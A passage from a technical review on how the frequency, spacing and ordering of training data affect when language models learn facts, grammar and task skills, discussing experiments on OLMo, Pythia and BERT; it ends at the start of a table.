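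Experiments on larger models have given conflicting results about how much paraphrases help. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars. They showed the models some passages ten times word for word, others in ten different wordings, and others only once. Exact copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences, but the models forgot facts learned this way faster. By the end of the experiment, copies and paraphrases had produced similar improvements.

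*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to batch size. With exact copies, performance improved for about 20 exposures and then fell sharply as the model overfitted. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40. Paraphrases outperformed exact copies only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and were slightly harmful at 1 billion. With larger batches, exact copies worked almost as well as paraphrases on the main measure. Chang, Park and colleagues had used batches of 2,048 sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li, whose earlier study favored paraphrases, had used 96.

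Paraphrases don't help with every kind of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained models on facts written as statements, then asked for them in unfamiliar formats, such as a list. When the training text contained only statements, the models produced the right answer in the list format 0% of the time. When 5% of the facts also appeared as requests, accuracy rose to 38% on other facts that the models had seen only as statements. When that 5% appeared as additional paraphrased statements instead, accuracy was 0.3%. The models had evidently stored many facts that they couldn't produce in the new format because they lacked practice with requests in general, which a count of mentions for each fact doesn't measure.

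### Spacing and forgetting

The count also leaves out when the mentions occur. In the experiments with fictional passages, the probability of the right answer jumped each time a model trained on a passage and then sank again. The model retained a share R of its improvement, and between times t₁ and t₂ after the last exposure this share fell by

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁).

The model therefore loses the same share of the improvement with each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure. For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of training, the constant a for exact wording was 0.25 with copies and 0.21 with paraphrases, so forgetting was about a fifth faster with copies.

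Chang, Park and colleagues hypothesize that a model can learn a fact only if the gap between mentions stays below some limit. If the fact comes up again before its last gain has faded, the gains add up until the model can state it. If the gap is longer, each mention starts almost from nothing. For example, if a gain lasts for 5 billion tokens, the model will eventually learn a fact that appears every billion tokens, but not one that appears every 10 billion, however long training continues. The researchers estimated how long gains last by extending the fitted lines to zero.

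The longest useful gap between exposures depends on the training setup. When the batch size was cut from 2,048 to 128, the estimated number of tokens it takes to lose a gain completely fell by a factor of dozens. Each exposure produced a larger gain in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but the gain was no larger late in training than early. Later checkpoints can recall more facts mainly because more facts have appeared often enough in training by then.

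Forgetting and competition for capacity both imply that a model may never learn a sufficiently rare fact, but they differ on whether the spacing of mentions matters. If capacity alone sets the limit, only a fact's share of the corpus should matter. If forgetting sets the limit, a model should learn a fact from 100 mentions close together and later forget it, but may never learn it from 100 mentions spread evenly. Training models of several sizes on both schedules, with the same number of mentions, would help to separate the explanations.

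New facts can also overwrite old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back into the training data only partly helped.

### Facts a model can work out

A model may correctly answer a question about a fact that never appears in its training corpus. For example, it can name the country of Dante's birth if it has learned that Dante was born in Florence and that Florence is in Italy. The relevant evidence then includes every mention of Florence's location, most of which have nothing to do with Dante.

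Models can also learn facts indirectly from text in another language. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that OLMo-7B recalled some facts in Catalan and other languages even though they were rare in those languages, usually because they were common in English. This transfer was limited and mostly involved relations between named entities. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 of the 1,197 facts even though their counts fell below the best frequency cutoff for predicting recall. In English, there were only seven such facts.

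Models may also recall a fact more easily in the direction the source text states it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed the order. With multiple-choice answers, models did at least about as well on the reversed questions, so they had stored a usable connection but had trouble producing the answer in reverse. Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In models designed to reason, it also recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Some of the correct answers about unencoded facts were probably inferences or good guesses.

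Studies of frequency can easily miss facts that a model infers by combining other facts. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, discarded every question for which they found no relevant documents, because finding none usually meant that the software had misidentified an entity. This was a sensible way to remove errors, but it also removed any question that a model could answer only by inference.

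## Grammar and task skills: the observed order and the problem of counting

Researchers have measured when models learn many skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject or continuing a number sequence, and found that different models learn them in much the same order. It is hard to tell whether frequency is responsible, because how often each skill is useful in the training text is mostly unknown. Software can search a corpus for a fact's subject and answer, but these skills can involve almost any words, so there is nothing as definite to search for.

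### Ninety-one tasks

Liu, Sun and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They chained simple tasks to make 38 composite ones, such as translating "hello" into French and spelling the result backwards ("ruojnob").

The researchers tested models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, and counted a task as learned when accuracy reached 80%. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first. They then learned to switch letters between upper and lower case, followed by plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks that included many of the composites.

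Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlations between learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The lowest was between the smallest model, a Pythia, and the largest, an OLMo-2 model about 30 times its size. These figures include tasks that a model never learned, which are tied for last place. If two models fail the same twenty tasks, their rankings match on all twenty, but that isn't evidence about the order in which a stronger model would learn them.

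The composite task emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. The test is lenient because a composite that passes the threshold at the same checkpoint as its components counts as following the expected order. A composite that a model never learns also can't violate that order, and accuracy on the composites that involve spelling backwards mostly stayed at zero.

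Some of the inversions may come from the way the tasks were built. All three composites that came before both their components involve finding a first letter. In the published examples, the simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word, which may be easier. A model could also learn some composites directly. Headlines contain "RUNNING" as well as "RUN", so a model might not need to form the word and capitalize it in two steps.

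### How the threshold changes the order

The agreement between models depends heavily on the rule for deciding when a model has learned a task. Liu and colleagues compared four rules on 36 pairs of models:

| A task counts as learned when accuracy | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| first passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| passes 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
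| reaches half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| reaches 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, switching from the first rule to the third lowers the correlation from 0.72 to 0.09.

Liu and colleagues favor the fixed thresholds. A weak model may reach half of its own best score early without being able to do the task usefully, while a stronger model needs a higher score to pass its threshold. Relative thresholds are also noisy. Some tasks have 20 or fewer test questions, so one lucky answer can raise accuracy by five percentage points or more. On a true-or-false task, half of the best score is at most 50%, which a model can reach by guessing.

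But fixed thresholds can exaggerate the agreement between models, because whether a model passes 80% on a task depends on its final accuracy as well as on when it improves. Suppose two models both finish training at 95% on pronouns and 60% on word problems. With an 80% threshold, both count as learning pronouns first, even if one made all its progress on word problems before it made any on pronouns. Some of the correlation of 0.8 may therefore come from models finishing training with low accuracy on the same tasks. The frequency hypothesis is about when models learn things, and the timing may be a good deal less similar across models than the correlation suggests.

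### Shared frequencies or shared difficulty

Models trained on different corpora could learn in a similar order because the corpora are alike. Any large sample of English web text contains far more plurals than arithmetic word problems. The orders could also be similar because some tasks are harder than others for any network of this type, or because some tasks depend on others. Liu and colleagues did not count how often each task is useful in the training data, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

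The tasks at either end of the order can't show whether frequency or difficulty matters more, because both predict the same order for them. Copying earlier text is useful almost everywhere and takes little computation. French words spelled backwards hardly ever occur, and spelling backwards is awkward for a model that processes text in chunks of several letters.

Amber and Crystal are both 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, but they were trained on deliberately different data. Amber's was mostly ordinary text, while Crystal's was heavy on code. With the 80% threshold, their learning orders correlated at 0.87, above the average for all pairs. With the two relative thresholds, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.63, close to the average.

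This is weaker evidence against frequency than it seems, because a different mixture should produce a different order only if it changes which skills are more frequent, and altering the share of code does this less than one might expect. If ordinary text falls from 90% of a corpus to 50%, every skill that is useful only in ordinary text becomes 44% rarer, and the order among those skills stays the same. Most of the 91 tasks, including translation and pronouns, are probably close to this case.

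The frequency hypothesis predicts a change in learning order mainly for skills that code and ordinary text require at different rates. Suppose that switching between upper and lower case helps on one token in 10,000 in code and one in 100,000 in ordinary text. Raising the share of code from 10% to 50% would then make this skill about 2.9 times as frequent, and about five times as frequent relative to translation. A model trained on the 50% mix should learn case switching before translation if translation was less than five times as frequent as case switching in the 10% mix. A correlation over all 91 tasks could easily hide a few changes of this kind.

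A better test would compare the two models task by task. Researchers could divide Crystal's acquisition time for each task by Amber's and check whether the ratio is lower for tasks that are more common in Crystal's corpus than in Amber's. This would cancel out most of the effect of difficulty, because a task should be about equally hard for two 7-billion-parameter models. However, the test would require counts of each task in both corpora.

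### Grammar

The same question came up earlier in studies of grammar. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues used a test called BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical one with an error. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

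The researchers compared models by their accuracies on the 67 sets. Four small GPT-2 models with different random starting parameters had very similar accuracies across the sets after 10,000 steps. Their accuracies also correlated above 0.9 with those of a larger GPT-2 model at the same perplexity. Training on web pages, film subtitles or news instead of books and Wikipedia made more difference than changing the starting parameters, but the difference shrank as training continued.

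The frequency hypothesis could explain this. Subtitles probably contain many more questions than news does, so a model trained on subtitles might learn questions sooner than one trained on news, and the two might still end up with similar abilities once both corpora had provided enough examples. But Choshen and colleagues correlated accuracies at given points in training, not acquisition times, and they did not relate the differences to counts of particular constructions.

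Word frequency alone can look like grammatical knowledge. A unigram model, which ignores context, chose the right sentence every time in seven of the 67 sets and 98% of the time in another. In eight more it was always wrong. Early in training, a small GPT-2 model succeeded on six of the eight sets that the unigram model handled well. On some sets, accuracy started high and later fell. In one of these, always preferring pronouns like "she" to pronouns like "herself" gives a perfect score. If we dated learning by the first time accuracy passes a threshold, we would conclude that the model learned this piece of grammar at the start of training, when it had learned only a crude preference.

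Sentence length and the depth of grammatical structure, two general measures of complexity, predicted accuracy poorly. Difficulty must therefore depend on something more specific to each construction.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compares embedded questions with pseudo-clefts. Both contain a filler-gap dependency, in which a word like "who" belongs with an empty position later in the sentence. In the embedded question "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked". In the pseudo-cleft "Who the dancer is listening to is the teacher", "who" is the object of "listening to". Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a collection of English text annotated for grammar.

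The researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "who" and "that". They copied the internal activity at one point in the network from one sentence to the other and measured how much the prediction of the next word changed. A large change shows that the activity at that point carries information about the filler. The effect was close to its final strength by training step 4,000 for embedded questions, but still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts.

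This is the order that frequency predicts, but one pair of constructions is weak evidence. If frequency had no effect, there would still be a 50% chance that the model learned the more common construction first. The two also differ in structure, since a pseudo-cleft has a whole clause as its subject and the model has to predict "is" after it, while an embedded question can end there. The frequencies don't come from Pythia's training corpus, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

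The timing is also imprecise, because the study used only six checkpoints, with none between step 10,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. Pseudo-clefts took at least 2.5 times as long to learn as embedded questions, and possibly more than 30 times as long. This range includes both the ratio of 15 that the simplest frequency theory predicts and the ratio of 4 that would follow from the square-root rule derived for sparse artificial grammars.

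Kumon and Yanaka studied seven filler-gap constructions and report that the trend was consistent across them. Ranking all seven by frequency in the Pile and by acquisition time would be a much stronger test, since the two orders would have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of matching perfectly by luck.

The seven constructions eventually rely on the same few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Training on embedded questions may therefore also improve the mechanism that handles pseudo-clefts. If it does, a count of pseudo-clefts would miss most of the relevant examples.

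### Finding skills by clustering gradients

The 91 tasks probably overlap in a similar way. Liu and colleagues represented each task by the network's internal activity on prompts it answered correctly. They could predict the learning curve of a held-out composite task from the curves of tasks with similar representations, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. If similar tasks share internal computations, the frequency that matters is how often those computations are needed to predict the text. A useful count would therefore start from those computations rather than from a list of tasks people thought of.

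Michaud and colleagues attempted this with a method they call Quanta Discovery from Gradients. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, changing those parts should affect both predictions in similar ways, so the gradients should be similar. The method has five steps:

1. Run the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters apart from those that represent the vocabulary, on held-out text from the Pile. Choose 10,000 tokens to which it gives a probability above about 90%, leaving out any that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the same text.
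2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each token.
3. Measure the angle between the gradients for every pair of tokens. A small angle means that the two predictions probably depend on the same parts of the network.
4. Sort the tokens into groups with spectral clustering, an algorithm that looks for groups with high similarity inside them and low similarity between them. The researchers choose the number of groups in advance, and Michaud and colleagues tried many different numbers.
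5. Rank the clusters by size and plot size against rank on logarithmic axes. If size falls as a power of rank, the points form a straight line, and its slope is the exponent.

Many of the clusters make sense. In one, the model continues a numerical sequence, and the numbers it predicts vary from case to case. In most clusters it predicts the same token each time, but usually for a consistent reason.

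Given how fast Pythia's loss falls with model size, the quantization model predicts that a log-log plot of cluster size against rank has a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope between the 100th and 1,000th largest clusters was −1.24. The 1,000th cluster would be 12 times smaller than the 100th at the predicted slope and 17 times smaller at the measured slope.

Michaud and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the measured slope, which makes it compatible with the theory but also with a wide range of other slopes. On the sparse parity task, their method gave a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. That error is nearly twice the gap between the measured and predicted slopes for Pythia. The sample is also small, since 10,000 tokens in 1,000 clusters average only ten per cluster.

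Even an exact match would be evidence only about the distribution of frequencies, because the slope would be the same if the model had learned the clusters in reverse order. To test the order of learning, researchers would have to find out when the model learned to predict each cluster's tokens and compare that with the cluster's size. Michaud and colleagues evaluated the four smallest Pythia models at 143 checkpoints each, but they used the results to study how the losses were distributed, not when the models learned each cluster.

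The clusters would cover only part of the order anyway. They contain only tokens that the smallest model predicts confidently, so they exclude anything that only larger models learn. The filter in the first step removes much of the copying, which was the first skill to appear in the study of 91 tasks. The method also puts each token in a single cluster, even if predicting it depends on several quanta.

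### Following features across checkpoints

With newer methods, researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to something recognizable, such as plural nouns. A crosscoder breaks down a network's activity at many checkpoints into one shared list of features, so researchers can measure how strong each feature is at every checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most lasting features began to form around step 1,000, by which time the models had largely learned unigram and bigram statistics. In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognize a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research found that the mechanism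 for repeated sequences depends on the one for previous tokens, which may explain why these features appeared in this order.

Ge and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features, from 1 for a single word to 5 for varied contexts with a common theme. More complex features tended to reach their peak strength later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so rated complexity explains less than 10% of the variation in timing.

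They did not compare timing with frequency, although researchers can easily measure a crosscoder feature's frequency by running the model on a sample of text and counting how often the feature is active. This count would be closer to use frequency than a word count is. It might also help separate frequency from complexity, since a feature for a broad theme could be active more often than a feature for one rare word.

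The result would need careful interpretation because Ge and colleagues' training method penalizes frequently active features, which may lead the crosscoder to split a common pattern into several rarer ones. They did see some splitting among very active features. A feature can also be active without improving the prediction, and counting those activations would overstate how often the model uses it.

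Other studies of features also focus on when they appear. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features for particular concepts emerge. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features in Pythia that first detect particular tokens and later whole categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. These changes continue after accuracy has leveled off. If a feature comes to cover more cases during training, its frequency changes, so a single count can't describe it throughout.

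A model can also represent something internally before this affects its output. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal state of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. By training step 512 the classifiers were almost always right, but the model was still choosing between singular and plural verbs at chance level. An acquisition time based on the model's answers would therefore be later than one based on its internal state.

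The length of this delay depends partly on training settings. He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate, which determines how much the readout changes at each step. With a higher rate, the models' outputs caught up with their internal states sooner, while the final losses were nearly the same. Acquisition times can therefore shift without any change to the corpus.

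In Pythia, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, within the first 3.4 billion tokens. This period overlaps with the n-gram stages and with the learning of many common words. The change probably had little effect on the order of the 91 tasks, because the gaps between that study's checkpoints were much longer than this period.

Word frequency could affect the delay too. Each time a token occurs in the training text, the update moves that token's row of the readout towards the current internal state, so the rows for common tokens get many more of these updates. A model might therefore make "is" and "are" agree with their subjects before it does so with rarer verbs, even if it recognized the subject's number equally early in both cases.

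## Experiments that change how often something appears

In natural text, frequency correlates with nearly everything else that could determine when a model learns something. A regression can separate frequency only from the properties that researchers thought to measure. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the same kind of model on two corpora that differ in how often something appears. If nothing else differs, frequency must be responsible for any change in when the model learns it.

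In practice, experiments that change how often something appears usually change something else too. Extra examples often add variety, because they contain new words or sentences instead of repeats. Researchers can also change the timing, by moving examples earlier or later while the total stays the same. What an experiment shows about the frequency hypothesis depends on whether it changed the number of examples, their variety or their timing.

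### Adding comparisons to the training text

Chan and colleagues tested the hypothesis most directly, using comparisons of which of two countries is larger. They trained 163-million-parameter models from scratch on about 1.1 billion tokens, going through the text twice. The text came from the OLMo-2 corpus, except for artificial comparisons such as "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is Brazil", which made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the total.

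Every 200 steps, the researchers asked the model about pairs of countries in both orders. They then fitted a regression that predicted the model's choice from three things: which country had been mentioned more in the training text so far, which country came first in the question, and which country is actually larger. To measure how much the model relied on each one, they removed it from the regression and recorded the drop in accuracy.

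In all four conditions, the models first tended to name the country with more mentions. This tendency peaked at about step 200 and faded by step 1,000. After that, the models' behavior depended on the share of comparisons.

| Share of comparisons | Tokens of comparisons in the whole run | After the frequency phase | Correct method appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Choice by position until the end | Never |
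| 0.01% | 0.2 million | Choice by position until the end | Never |
| 0.1% | 2 million | Choice by position for a while | Around step 2,500 |
| 1% | 20 million | No position phase | Within 1,000 steps |

The models that learned to compare were probably not just memorizing pairs. In another run at 1%, the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of the artificial comparisons, and the correct method became about as important on those pairs as on the others.

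The model therefore learned the skill earlier when it saw more comparisons, as the frequency hypothesis predicts. The size of the effect is harder to judge. If the model needed a fixed number of examples, ten times as many comparisons should have moved the start from step 2,500 to step 250, but "within 1,000 steps" is too imprecise to test this. The learning rate was also rising until step 800, which would slow any learning before then.

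Chan and colleagues interpret the failure at 0.01% as a threshold, like the one Gu and colleagues found with biographies, but the run may have been too short. By step 2,500, the model with 0.1% had trained on about 660,000 tokens of comparisons, while the model with 0.01% had trained on only 200,000 by the end. If both needed the same number of examples, the second would have started to compare at around step 25,000, but training stopped at step 7,560. Lowering the share to 0.01% also made the comparisons less varied. At roughly 20 tokens each, one pass through the text would include about 5,000 comparisons, too few to cover the 23,220 pairs of countries.

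### When common names provide a shortcut

The frequency of the skill and the frequencies of the country names had opposite effects. In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues kept comparisons at 0.1% and evened out how often each country was mentioned in the natural text, the artificial comparisons or both. In the original natural text, mentions per country ranged from 26 to about 166,000, while in the evened-out version almost every country had about 10,000.

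With the original natural text, the models went through a strong frequency phase whether or not the comparisons were even. With even natural text, the phase was much weaker. When the comparisons were even too, the phase almost vanished and the correct method appeared earliest. The results were similar for questions about the size of countries' economies. For questions about which of two people was born later, the distribution in the comparisons mattered more, perhaps because natural text rarely mentions most of these people.

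One explanation for the delay is that naming the more famous country often gives the right answer. Larger countries tend to get more mentions, and the logarithms of area and mentions correlate at 0.62. A model that has learned only which names are common already gets many answers right, so it gains less from learning to compare areas.

But evening out the mentions also gave the rarest countries hundreds of times more text. The test includes obscure countries, so the models may have learned faster because they had enough information about them. The researchers also had to select different documents, with less about American politics and more about places like Madagascar, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the results. Invented countries would allow a cleaner test, because their areas could be made unrelated to how often they appeared. The shortcut would then be useless even if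 the mentions were very uneven.

In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, making some people much more common than others shortened the plateau before recall, so uneven frequencies don't always slow learning. How often a person appeared gave no hint about the right answer, so the model had no similar shortcut to learn.

The same phases appear in OLMo-2 models trained without any added comparisons. At all four sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the models at first chose countries by frequency and later in training by position. The two smaller models never began to compare correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model did so after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Since comparisons were needed about equally often in the natural text used to train each model, the difference must come from size or training settings.

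Chan and colleagues also gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, each asked in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller". At the model's first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its answers for 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine versions where the correct answer was the smaller or earlier item. The more common name is usually wrong in those versions, so the early answers were not a sign of partial knowledge. Because nobody changed the training data of these large models, the results show that the phases occur at scale but not that word frequencies cause them there.

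### Sixty verbs at controlled frequencies

An earlier experiment separated the frequency of a verb form from the frequency of the verb's other form. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT chooses the singular or plural form of a verb to match its subject. They used grammatical but meaningless sentences in which only the subject indicated the correct form.

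In BERT's ordinary training data, a form's overall frequency and its frequency relative to the competing form both seemed to matter. The error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. But a common form also tends to be common relative to its competitor, so this comparison can't show which of the two frequencies matters.

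The researchers removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put some back. In nine BERT training runs, each form of each verb appeared between 1 and 10,000 times, with singular and plural equally common. The error rate fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. In other runs, the researchers fixed the frequency of one form at 100 or 1,000 and varied the other form. BERT made more errors on the fixed form as the other form became more common.

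The two kinds of error had different causes. The researchers trained small classifiers to detect from BERT's internal state whether a verb form was singular or plural. The classifiers often failed on rare forms, and these failures accounted for much of the error. A common competitor did not affect the classifiers. BERT still had the information it needed but predicted the more common word, much as the early models of Chan and colleagues named the more famous country.

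BERT needed between 10 and 100 occurrences of a verb form to learn whether it was singular or plural. If it needs a similar number during training, it should learn common verbs first, as the frequency hypothesis predicts. But Wei and colleagues measured errors only after training, not when BERT learned each verb. They also changed the number of different sentences a verb appeared in along with its total frequency. BERT trained for 4 million steps on 2.3 billion tokens, so it almost certainly processed each sentence many times, and a verb with one occurrence would have appeared repeatedly in the same sentence.

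The experiment also left BERT's exposure to the agreement rule largely unchanged, because thousands of other verbs in the training data still followed it. BERT made errors on 17.6% of the meaningless sentences whose subject and verb had never occurred together in training, compared with 15.6% when they had. It learned little from each verb's own occurrences beyond whether that verb form was singular or plural.

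### Learning without direct examples

Removal experiments delete every direct example of a construction from the training data. If models could learn the construction only from such examples, they should then never learn it.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which put "a" before a plural noun. Their 100-million-word corpus contained 2,448 of these phrases, which appeared in about 0.02% of its utterances. A model passed a test item only if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as one with the adjective and number swapped. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items. Models trained without any of the detected examples still passed 47%, while simple n-gram models passed none. The search may have missed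 a few examples, but control experiments suggested that these made little difference.

The researchers also replaced the phrases with an order that English doesn't allow, as in "ninety whopping a pages". The resulting models saw more than 2,000 examples of this artificial order and passed 37% of the items on an equivalent test of it. They passed about 43% on the real construction, which they had never seen. They did better on it evidently because it fits in with the rest of English.

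Much of the help with the unseen construction came from more common ones. The corpus contained 62,744 phrases like "a few days" or "six months is a long time", in which a plural quantity behaves like a singular. When Misra and Mahowald removed these along with the 2,448 direct examples, the models gave the unseen construction a clearly lower score. Removing much more unrelated text had less effect, and removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars", which look more like the unseen construction, had almost none. The related phrases mattered much less when the direct examples were still in the corpus.

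Another of their experiments changed variety while keeping frequency fixed. They split the direct examples into halves of 1,224 each, one with a wider range of words than the other. Models usually learned the construction better from the more varied half, but variety in the numbers made little difference.

Models can also learn other constructions from indirect evidence. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) took a range of constructions from BLiMP, the grammar test described earlier, and for each one trained new models on text with the direct evidence removed. Both transformers and LSTMs still did surprisingly well. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that the losses in accuracy were generally small. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also found limited effects,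 which varied with the construction and the type of model. In some cases removal seemed to help, possibly because the removed sentences were complex and the remaining text was easier to learn from.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the indirect evidence using influence functions, which estimate from gradients how strongly each training sentence affects a given behavior. For each of 15 constructions, they identified the 60,000 (about 2.5% of the corpus) most influential sentences that contained no direct example of the construction, then trained new models without them. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

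For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, removing the indirect evidence also did more damage than removing 60,000 direct examples. That comparison is biased toward the indirect evidence, because the researchers removed the most influential indirect sentences but chose the direct ones at random.

The line between direct and indirect evidence depends on what counts as the same skill. For agreement between words like "this" and the following noun, the filter removed only phrases whose nouns appeared in the test. A sentence containing "those products" therefore counted as indirect evidence for choosing "this sketch" over "this sketches". A count of use frequency would include it as a direct example of the skill. The filters for plurals and passives work the same way, so in these cases removal hardly changed how often the skill was useful.

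Other cases are a problem for simple counts, because a construction can be absent from the training data while tens of thousands of sentences there help a model learn it. A count could allow for this by including related constructions at a reduced weight. If each of the 62,744 phrases like "a few days" helped a model learn "a beautiful five days" a twentieth as much as a direct example does, together they would be worth about 3,100 direct examples, more than the 2,448 in the corpus.

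The frequency hypothesis may still hold in this form, but it is harder to test, because anyone could explain a rare skill that a model learned early by pointing to related text that nobody had counted. Researchers would first have to estimate how much weight to give related text, for example by removing different amounts of it, and then use those estimates to predict acquisition times in new models. The removal experiments measured how well models had learned a construction, not when, so they provide only part of what such a test needs.

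### Changing the mixture during training

Showing a model certain text more often at the right point in training can speed up learning. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated when it learned each of 1 billion tokens. They ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they continued training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked, the loss on separate validation text fell 11% faster. In another run, they kept adjusting the mixture according to how much the loss on each passage was likely to fall, which gave a speedup of about 1.12 times.

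These interventions changed total frequency, timing, and probably the mix of subjects. The result is an average over all the validation text, so it doesn't show whether models learned the skills in the added passages sooner than other skills.

Wang and colleagues studied this with artificial arithmetic problems of ten lengths. They recorded when a reference model learned each problem, then restarted it from checkpoints at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000. Each time, they moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from problems learned very early to a narrow group of other problems. When the reference model had learned that group soon after the checkpoint, training reached its target about 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, respectively. With the extra practice, the model learned the problems earlier, but each drop in loss was no steeper.

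The same increase had little effect, or was slightly harmful, when the model was far from ready to learn the problems or had learned them long before. The researchers also took some problems that the reference model never learned and replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. Although these problems made up 5% of the mixture, the loss over the next 10,000 steps hardly changed. Another example of a problem the model isn't ready for may therefore help no more than noise, at least in the short term, which the simplest frequency theories don't allow for.

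The overall order of learning changed little when Wang and colleagues replaced a mixture with equal numbers of problems of each length with one in which the longest problems were about 100 times rarer than the shortest. The positions of individual problems in the two learning orders correlated at 0.87. This was a weak test of whether frequency can reverse the order, because the second mixture made long problems rarer and the model already learned those last. A mixture in which the longest problems were the most common would be a much better test.

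### Changing only the order of the data

Rearranging the training data leaves total frequency and variety unchanged. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the same passages in four orders. One order was random. The other three sorted passages from lowest to highest by the average frequency of their words, the age at which people typically learn the words, or the variety of their verbs. For models with 1 billion parameters, they compared only the random and verb-variety orders.

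To compare the training runs, the researchers tracked 14 statistics of the smallest model's parameters and used a hidden Markov model to divide these measurements into a few recurring states, or phases. The runs passed through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the training data, but spent different amounts of time in each. For example, sorting the data by word frequency made one of the intermediate phases longer.

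The models may still have learned skills in different orders, because the phases describe their parameters rather than what they could do. For example, two models could pass through the same phases while learning plurals and questions in opposite orders. The statistical method also used the same five states for every run, so it could detect a different route through them but was not designed to find a new kind of phase.

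Timing affected some final abilities. On a test of phrases such as "at most two", models trained in order of word frequency scored about 14 percentage points lower on average than those trained in random order, although at 410 million parameters they scored slightly higher. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, but not at 410 million parameters. Every model of a given size trained on the same passages, so total frequency can't explain these differences.

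The order by word frequency started with passages full of rare words, not common ones. It gave a frequency of zero to anything missing from its word list, so much of the early text was computer code, and ordinary web pages came mostly at the end. Code is often repetitive, and passages with rarer words were easier for the models to predict on average. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't tell whether the effects come from the words or from the kind of text. They suggest sorting passages within each source, which would keep the balance of code, web pages and other text steady throughout training.

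## Experiments that hold frequency equal: difficulty and prerequisites

Frequency alone does not set the order of learning. Using artificial tasks whose frequencies they control, researchers have found that a network may learn one task long before another that is just as common, because the later one is harder or builds on the earlier one.

### When the rarer skill comes first

Suppose a skill's learning time equals its difficulty divided by its frequency. If we measure time in tokens, difficulty is the number of useful examples the model needs.

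| Skill | Share of tokens that use it | Difficulty | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
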